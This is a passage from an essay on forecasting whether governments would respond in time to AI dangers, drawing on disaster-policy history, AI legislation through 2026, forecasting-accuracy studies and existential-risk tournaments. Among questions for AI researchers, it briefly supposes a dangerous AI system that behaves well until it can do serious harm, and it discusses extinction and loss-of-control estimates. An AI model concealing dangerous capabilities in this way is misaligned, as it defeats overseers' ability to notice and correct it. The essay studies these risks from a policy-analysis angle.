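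In Birkland's model, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the attention a disaster gets depends on media coverage, the deaths and damage, the size of the area affected, the number of groups that mobilise to discuss it, and attitudes towards existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. One reason, according to a reading summary from the same course, is that earthquake specialists form a broad and cohesive coalition that pushes for prevention, whereas debate after a hurricane is mostly about relief. Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ from both because people can blame somebody, so the story of who caused the damage matters a great deal.

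Public outrage at the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, for example, ended a fourteen-year logjam, according to the publisher's description of Birkland's book. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. That may count as a fast response when measured from the spill, but the problem and the proposed solutions were much older.

To predict whether institutions would respond in time to an AI disaster, a forecaster needs to know more than its size. A political scientist would also ask whether an organised group already has a bill ready and whether the public could tell who was to blame. An AI system that shut down a city's hospitals would probably meet both conditions, while a slow loss of human control over thousands of routine decisions might meet neither.

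Legislators can also pass a law without understanding the problem. In *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, Reiners (2007) notes that Birkland distinguishes policy change from policy learning in his later book. A government could respond to an AI disaster by banning only the product involved and leaving every similar product on sale. That would count as a response in the historical statistics, but the risk would be almost unchanged.

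### Dating three historical cases

Historians can quantify the four stages with a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a similar event is, or how quickly it would happen. The small class used here contains three dangers that eventually led to binding rules: ozone layer damage from chemicals called CFCs, birth defects from the sedative thalidomide, and poisoning from lead in petrol.

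| | Ozone depletion | Thalidomide | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | June 1974: two chemists publish a warning about CFCs | November 1961: a German paediatrician warns the manufacturer | October 1924: five American refinery workers die |
| Agreeing | September 1976: the US National Academy of Sciences accepts the danger | November 1961: the manufacturer withdraws the drug in West Germany | December 1973: the US Environmental Protection Agency finds a danger to public health |
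| Adopting | September 1987: countries sign the Montreal Protocol | October 1962: the US Congress tightens drug law | December 1973: the agency orders a phase-down |
| Enforcing | January 1989: the treaty takes effect | February 1963: new rules on drug trials take effect | March 1976: an appeals court upholds the order |
| **Total** | **14.5 years** | **1.2 years** | **51.4 years** |

The median is 14.5 years and the mean is 22.4. The cases differ too much for either to be a good forecast, but the table does show which stages took longest. With leaded petrol, nearly all the time was spent reaching agreement. A government committee reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, and industry-funded scientists dominated the subject for decades. With ozone, agreement took two years and adoption took eleven, because many countries had to accept the same rule.

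Each date is also a judgment that another historian could dispute. Doctors had linked thalidomide to nerve damage by 1960, before anyone linked it to birth defects. The American response was fast partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing a drug bill before the scandal, and the United States had never approved thalidomide. Britain, where many children were affected, passed its Medicines Act in 1968, and West Germany passed a comprehensive drug law in 1976. Measuring the thalidomide lag to those laws instead of the American one would raise it from about one year to roughly seven or fifteen.

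### Adding the cases without a response

All three cases ended in a rule, which is partly why they are famous. A fair reference class must also include dangers that people noticed but institutions never controlled. Three candidates are antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming warned about in 1945; collisions between pieces of space debris, which two NASA scientists warned about in 1978; and climate change, which a US National Academy of Sciences panel warned about in 1979. Governments have acted on all three, but as of December 2026 no treaty had set a binding limit on the worldwide use of antibiotics, the creation of debris or the total emissions of the major economies.

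These lags have no end date, so they can't go into an average. But we can still count how many of the six dangers had met with a binding response within a given time:

| Time between warning and serious harm | Response in time, first three cases | Response in time, all six |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 20 years | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The median lag also rises, from 14.5 years to more than 47, because four of the six cases took at least that long or are still open.

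Adding only failures would bias the estimate the other way. Many dangers get a quick response and are then forgotten. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators approved new automatic trading halts five weeks later. They could do this without waiting for Congress because they already had the legal power. Some warnings are also mistaken, and a government that ignores a false alarm hasn't failed. To avoid bias, a historian would want dozens of cases, chosen by a rule fixed in advance and without regard to how they ended.

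The six cases also needed two kinds of response. Ozone, antibiotics, debris and climate each needed a treaty, but only one of the four has a binding one. Thalidomide and leaded petrol needed only national laws, and got them. Which group AI belongs to depends on how many countries can build dangerous systems, which is largely a question for AI researchers. If only two or three can, responding would be harder than passing a national law but much easier than negotiating with every country.

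None of these versions supports 95%. Mara could still be right, but she would need specific reasons to think governments would handle AI better than they handled most of these dangers. One possible reason is that a few companies build the leading systems, so regulators would have fewer firms to watch than they did with petrol.

### Would slow diffusion leave enough time?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another possible reason for confidence. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which takes decades, so fast progress in the laboratory doesn't mean fast effects on society. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. For example, a sepsis-detection tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of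 cases in hospitals, and experiences like that make hospitals and regulators cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on history. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and aviation industries competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. But regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to show that a product caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media, and that if adoption is very rapid, regulators could intervene too late. They had seen no adoption that rapid in high-stakes work, and they left military AI out of their analysis.

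They would probably object to the table of six cases, since they say AI risk has no useful reference class. That is a good objection to estimating the chance of extinction from a list of past technologies, but it is weaker when the question is about a single step toward that outcome, such as whether institutions would respond in time. Legislatures have responded to hundreds of new dangers, and a forecaster who ignored all those cases would have only intuition to go on.

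The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. While hospitals deliberated about sepsis software, doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for permission. One survey cited in the reply found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

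Such figures can mislead, because they count people who use AI occasionally along with those who depend on it. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that the danger depends mostly on three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. If a company's own AI systems become dangerous while doing its research, the danger is the same even though hospitals are thirty years behind in adopting AI.

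Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim. The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal, and argued that its dangers in biology and computer security might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that slow diffusion was their argument about jobs. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They propose to counter misuse through resilience, meaning better defences across society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the security of hospitals and power grids. But even this case for calm, the best known, doesn't rely on governments acting quickly. They describe governments' work on resilience so far as "underwhelming", and they think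 that decades of accumulating veto points have hampered the American state.

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people can. They also agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous because nobody outside could oversee it. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The discovery wasn't fully independent,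 because Alpöge guided the early work, but it came more than two years before early 2029.

Both sides could accept the historical lags in the tables, since their dispute is about how much AI will change while institutions go through the four stages. If progress doubles in speed, a warning that would have come 20 years before the harm comes 10 years before it. If governments respond no faster or slower than they did, the response then comes in time in only one of the six cases, down from two.

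### The record to December 2026

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI Futures Project wrote in its 2025 reply that no law on catastrophic misalignment had yet passed anywhere. Then, that September, California's governor signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, 28 months after the statement and without a disaster to force it. If the statement marks the end of the noticing stage, governments have moved faster on AI than they did on ozone or leaded petrol.

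California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue only 72 hours to report. An Illinois law also requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

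These laws should help most with noticing problems. A duty to report incidents reduces the dependence on company goodwill that Vaughan found at NASA, though staff still have to recognise an incident as serious before they report it. The laws do much less to restrain companies, which can comply with SB 53 and still train a system that their own safety teams consider dangerous. Ozone regulation also began without limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and to sharing information, and limits on CFCs followed in 1987, after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. SB 53 could likewise lead to real limits, but the climate convention of 1992 began in much the same way and has not produced limits as effective as those on CFCs.

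Governments can also delay rules they have already adopted. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and planned to apply the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment then moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The same amendment banned AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, effective 2 December 2026. The contrast is unsurprising given Birkland's work, since fake nudes have obvious victims and an obvious culprit, while most high-risk uses of AI have not yet caused a disaster that the public remembers.

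International agreement is at an earlier stage. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. After the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. On the four-stage scale, the two governments have partly agreed that there is a danger and have adopted nothing binding.

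Strangely, people in the AI industry are themselves asking for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

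Petrol and chemical companies fought regulation for decades, so a historian might expect this support to shorten the adopting stage. The best precedent is DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, while AI companies have no other product to switch to. The AI companies' support may also be a reason for suspicion. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would write rules to suit itself. By early December the federal government had not adopted the plan.

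The record is evidence against the view that governments would do nothing before a disaster. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions would adapt, though in Europe they adapted partly by waiting. It also supports the AI Futures Project's worry about timing. New York's law will take effect about a year after the governor signed it, and in that year AI went from helping mathematicians to proving famous conjectures. For Mara and Jonas, the laws do more to raise the chance that governments would notice a danger in time than the chance that they would stop it.

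### What AI researchers still have to supply

Sociologists, political scientists and historians can estimate how long the four stages take, but not how long institutions will have. That depends on facts about the technology, and five questions cover most of them:

- Would early failures be visible, or would a dangerous system behave well until it could do serious harm?
- Could outsiders trace a failure to the AI system, as they can with a car crash, or would the cause remain in dispute, as it has with social media?
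- How many harmless incidents would look just like the dangerous one beforehand?
- How much time would separate the first clear warning from serious harm?
- Could people undo the harm if the response came a year late?

The third question comes from Vaughan's work, and AI researchers might not think to ask it. If a company sees a thousand odd results a month and one of them matters, it may have evidence of the danger without noticing it. Institutions can also look for the wrong thing. A guide on the website AI as Normal Technology notes that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the predicted scale, while most observers did not foresee the effects of AI companions and of chatbots that flatter their users.

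The answers combine in the same way as the estimates for the withdrawal question. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI researchers see a 30% chance of no usable warning, a 40% chance of two years' warning and a 30% chance of ten years', and that political scientists put the chance of an adequate response at 5%, 25% and 60% in the three cases. The overall chance of an adequate response is then 0.30 × 5% + 0.40 × 25% + 0.30 × 60%, or 29.5%.

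If incident-reporting laws make some hidden failures visible and move 20 percentage points from "no warning" to "two years", the overall chance rises by 4 points. If faster AI progress instead moves 20 points from "ten years" to "two years", the overall chance falls by 7 points.

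## How well experts forecast economic and social questions

Political scientists supplied three of the numbers behind that 29.5%, and studying governments may not make anyone good at predicting what they will do. Researchers have tested experts' forecasting skill on subjects other than AI by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Knowing a subject has usually helped less than most people would expect.

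### Specialists against outsiders

Philip Tetlock reported the best-known test in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included journalists, foreign policy specialists, economists and intelligence analysts, according to ayjay (2010). Over almost two decades, they answered questions such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada. As *Expert Political Judgment* explains, a typical question had three possible answers, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. ayjay's figure is 82,361, probably because it counts the three ratings for each question separately.

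Specialists forecast only as well as experts from other areas. Both groups beat a sample of Berkeley undergraduates, but they had trouble beating simple rules, such as assuming that leaders will lose office as often as they have in the past. CXO Advisory notes in a summary of the book that forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and that specialists did so by more than the experts from other areas.

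In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins passes on the economist Bryan Caplan's objection to the popular summary that "experts are no better than chimps throwing darts". Caplan argues that the questions were hard and the fixed options excluded absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, so random guessing did better than it would in ordinary life. Collins considers simple extrapolation a fairer benchmark, but the experts did poorly against that too. Because the outsiders were also accomplished professionals, the study shows that the last few years of specialisation added little to forecasting accuracy, and is not evidence that knowledge in general is useless.

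Specialists did forecast better on at least one subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that took up to 25 years to resolve. In both years, forecasters estimated which of about twenty countries would become declared nuclear powers. In 1997, they also estimated which of forty possible border changes and secessions would happen.

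| Average Brier score | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists were better at distinguishing countries that would build weapons from those that wouldn't. A plausible reason is that a weapons programme needs reactors and enriched uranium, which a specialist can look for years in advance, whereas a border can move after a war nobody expected.

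The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The specialists' advantage disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022, but grew when they assumed instead that Iran had acquired the bomb.

They also describe how knowledge can get lost when experts turn a judgment into a probability. Experts often judge how strongly a situation tends towards some outcome, for example how aggressive a regime is, and then have to give a probability for a particular period. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Someone who knows a great deal about deterrence can still wrongly answer 1% or 100%. A generalist who makes this conversion well may forecast more accurately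 than a specialist who understands the regime better.

### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

Tetlock's early questions were mostly about single events, while *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) covers forecasts of whole trends. The Collaborative invited behavioural, social and data scientists to predict twelve monthly measures of American society from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several kinds of racial and gender bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and received 39 months of past data. In the first round, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In a second round six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the remaining half-year.

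The organisers compared these forecasts with those from three mechanical rules. One repeated the historical average, one extended a straight line through past data, and one was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random steps like those in the past. In the first round, 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data.

| Social scientists were significantly more accurate than | First round | Second round |
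|---|---|---|
| Each of the three rules | 1 of 12 measures | 5 of 12 |
| The average of the three rules | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| The public | 4 of 12 | Not tested |

Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic, if a member had entered a forecasting tournament before, if their members came from several disciplines, and if they used simple statistical models. About four in ten forecasts relied on theory or intuition alone. In the first round, these were no more accurate than the public's, while forecasts that used past data were more accurate. The teams' confidence had no relation to their accuracy.

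Publications on the topic, the closest thing here to domain expertise, had a real but tiny effect, explaining less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. All the characteristics of teams and methods together explained about 4%. Accuracy depended far more on which measure a team was forecasting, since some trends are harder to predict than others.

The pandemic made this an unusually hard test. Many measures jumped in the first months and then drifted back, so teams that stayed close to the latest data did worse over the first six months than over the last six. The Forecasting Collaborative also suggests that George Floyd's death changed racial attitudes in ways that no one could have predicted from earlier data. But the teams could choose topics they knew, which should have helped them.

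For someone choosing judges on AI risk, the sample is a bigger limitation than the timing. The organisers targeted computational modellers, social psychologists, data scientists and researchers who study judgment. The questions were about moods and attitudes, and none was about whether an institution would act. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that training in social science makes people good forecasters in general, but they provide little evidence about whether a scholar of regulation can predict what a regulator will do.

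### Economists and recessions

Economists have a much longer public record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell. The average private forecast predicted a fall in only 5 of these cases in April of the year before, and in 118 by October of the recession year. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical.

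This sounds worse than it is, because these were forecasts of growth, not probabilities. Economies are in recession about 12% of the time. An economist who thinks the chance has risen to 35% should be worried but may still forecast slow growth, and if a recession follows, the study counts it as missed. The few early warnings were also somewhat informative. In April of the previous year, forecasters predicted 13 recessions, and 5 of them (38%) happened, about three times the base rate.

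A more serious criticism is that forecasters revise too slowly. By October of the year before each recession, they had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. They also underestimated booms. An and colleagues think forecasters may miss large swings because their models can't produce them and because they are reluctant to absorb surprising news. Economists who expect AI to add one percentage point to growth may be right, but their profession's record gives little reason to think they would foresee a sharp break from the usual range.

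Judging economists' calibration requires forecasts with stated uncertainty, which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected for decades. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the forecasters' stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors at short horizons but not beyond a year. The analysis covered 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that, in a Berkeley study of the same survey, forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, with little sign of a bias towards optimism.

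If the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey of AI and growth share this habit, the ranges they gave for 2030 and 2050 were too narrow, and their own uncertainty should make up even more of the variance.

### Calibration by subject

Few professions have such a record. One possible substitute is evidence from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. Traders commonly read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this reading against 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket.

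Le summarises each group of trades with a slope, b. Leaving aside any general lean towards yes or no, a price p then corresponds to a true frequency of:

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

If b is 1, prices are calibrated. If it is above 1, they are too timid, meaning too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. Applying Le's slopes for Kalshi to a price of 70 cents gives roughly these frequencies:

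| Subject | 3 to 6 hours ahead | 2 days to a week ahead | Over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 70% | 71% | 69% |

Prices became more underconfident (too close to 50%) at long horizons for almost every subject, and political prices were underconfident at nearly all horizons. Averaged over all prices and horizons, the gap between the price and how often the event happened was about 12 percentage points in politics and 1 to 2 points elsewhere. Polymarket's political prices were also underconfident. For weather a few hours ahead, traders seem to overreact to the latest forecast.

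The political prices were informative despite their poor calibration. Their Brier score, 0.119, was the lowest of the six subjects because they were unusually good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. This doesn't prove that politics is easier to forecast, since the subjects had different questions. An error that always runs in one direction is also easy to correct once someone has measured it.

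*The knowability of the future* (2026) examines about one million contracts on four platforms, in twelve domains and over horizons from hours to years. It reaches a more favorable conclusion, describing market probabilities as highly calibrated across platforms and domains despite systematic biases. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Five of Le's six subjects were close to calibrated, and politics supplied only 3% of the Kalshi contracts, so its errors would barely affect an average over all contracts. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that averages can also hide errors within one subject, because opposite errors at high and low prices can cancel out.

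The direction of a pricing error can depend on how contracts are counted. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied purchases on Polymarket at under 10 cents. These lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, were grouped and each group counted once. Le's figures have a similar weakness, because thousands of trades may concern a single election. After allowing for this, Le attributes roughly half of the variation in slopes to noise. Political prices were still too close to 50 percent after that correction, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that cheap political contracts were overpriced under both of their main methods.

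None of this measures the calibration of political scientists. The traders are whoever chose to bet, and they can copy polls, news reports and each other. Money gives some of them far more influence than others. On Kalshi, 0.15% of trades made up about 15% of the volume. A price also combines many opinions, and the combined forecast can be underconfident even if every individual is overconfident. Applying the market's correction to a political scientist's forecast, raising 70% to 81%, could make it worse, because Tetlock's experts and the professional economists tended to be overconfident.

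### Do these tests measure the wrong thing?

Many social scientists would say that their job is to study mechanisms (what causes what) and conditional effects (how much an outcome changes if something else does), not to predict next year's level of anything. The Forecasting Collaborative accepts part of this, noting that social science degrees emphasise explanation and seldom teach prediction. A forecasting tournament could therefore miss what these social scientists know. In a hypothetical example, a labour economist and a generalist predict employment among people who do and don't attend a training programme, and then an unexpected recession begins.

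| | With the programme | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist's forecast | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Generalist's forecast | 55% | 55% | None |
| Outcome | 57% | 47% | 10 points |

The generalist's forecasts of both levels are closer, so the generalist would win an ordinary forecasting tournament. But the economist was exactly right about the programme's effect, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to fund it.

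In a study published in 2018, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope had online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They asked 208 academics to predict how much effort the workers would make under each of 15 payments and psychological incentives. The academics' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. As a group, they predicted the amount of effort better than students and online workers did. But the non-experts ranked the incentives from most to least effective just as well, and academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar experiments didn't predict an academic's accuracy.

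The objection is partly right. Academics did know something about conditional effects, but the knowledge was spread across the group, and the usual credentials didn't identify who had it. Pressing keys for ten minutes is also very different from a government responding to a warning.

A better test would use policies that some places adopt before others, or that researchers assign at random. Specialists and generalists would predict the difference each policy makes before the results were known. For example, they might predict how much more reports of safety problems would rise in ten states that strengthened protection for whistleblowers than in similar states that didn't. The organisers would score only the predicted difference, and compare the scores with those from using the average effect in earlier studies and from a language model like those Vivalt tested. They could also give half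 of the generalists the specialists' written explanations. If those generalists predicted more accurately than the others, the specialists would have useful knowledge even if their own predictions were poor.

This test would need policies that somebody adopts. A forecast can't be scored if the event it assumes never happens, so the economists' forecasts of growth after rapid AI progress will stay untested unless that progress happens.

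Success on the test would also settle only part of Mara and Jonas's disagreement. They need the probability that governments act in time. A specialist who understands mechanisms could tell them how much an incident-reporting law should change that probability, but they would still need a starting estimate, and base rates have the better record for providing one.

### Fields without a score

Historians' forecasts have hardly been scored for accuracy. Some historians may have taken part in Tetlock's research, but the Forecasting Collaborative didn't specifically recruit them, and neither economic surveys nor prediction markets measure them as a group. Nearly the same is true of sociologists who study organisations. The lack of scores isn't evidence of poor judgment, but it means readers have to reason from the fields that have been scored.

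It is reasonable to assume by default that a historian's probability estimate is about as accurate as that of any well-informed professional who has read up on the question. The historian's confidence should be discounted, especially for forecasts more than a year ahead. The average of twenty historians' estimates is likely to be more accurate than the estimate of the most eminent among them. A historian's estimate deserves more weight if the question concerns a slow development with visible early signs, such as a nuclear weapons programme, and the historian has published on that exact topic and bases the estimate on a count of past cases. It deserves less weight if the question concerns a sudden change, which economists have usually failed to predict.

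Historians can also contribute without forecasting anything. Tetlock's experts were often less accurate than base rates. A historian who establishes when people responded to past warnings provides a base rate, even if a generalist then makes the forecast.

An expert whose field has no forecasting record can still build a personal one. According to CXO Advisory, people in Tetlock's data who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own. A historian's answers to fifty questions that resolve within a year will therefore be better evidence of that historian's judgment than the average score of any neighbouring discipline.

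## How well different groups have forecast AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, around thirty of whom specialised in AI. The tournament also included many short-run questions so that the institute could later compare people's accuracy with their views on extinction.

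### The 2022 tournament

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved on to mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another mixed team. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the institute paid them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

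| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

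Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such systems existed. The same was true of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his premises.

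Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes late. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. But video calls didn't bring the two sides of the 2023 collaboration to agreement either, so a better format might not have helped much.

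The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes from AI experts who were willing to spend months on this subject, and other AI experts may disagree.

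To reward forecasts that nobody could check for decades, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn more if they accurately predict what other participants will say. The people who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts and 0.24% among the top fifth, which was only five people. Hadshar points out a problem with treating high scores as evidence of good judgment. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew one another's views from years of discussion.

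### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

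But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and both favour such rules.

The groups differed more on AI. Four questions asked how well AI systems would do on tests of ability: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI did better than most participants expected on all four. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

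| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

Each ratio measures how strongly a result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', though both groups got all four questions wrong. The same improvement in language models raised all four results, so the questions are not independent. If they were, we could multiply the ratios, and the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four questions amount to one, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably closer to the lower estimate. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should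 end up roughly 70% or 80% in favour of the experts', which is a modest lead.

The average also covers only advances that happened. Someone who gave every possible AI advance a 90% chance would have scored highest, regardless of how many never arrived. On climate technology, experts were too optimistic, and more so than superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or they may have shared a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast.

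The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy doesn't help in deciding whom to believe about extinction. Some of the long-run estimates may still be better than others, and few of the 38 questions were about AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

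### Economists and AI researchers on the same questions

The tournament compared experts with generalists, but choosing between disciplines requires forecasts of the same event from each. METR collected such forecasts for an experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

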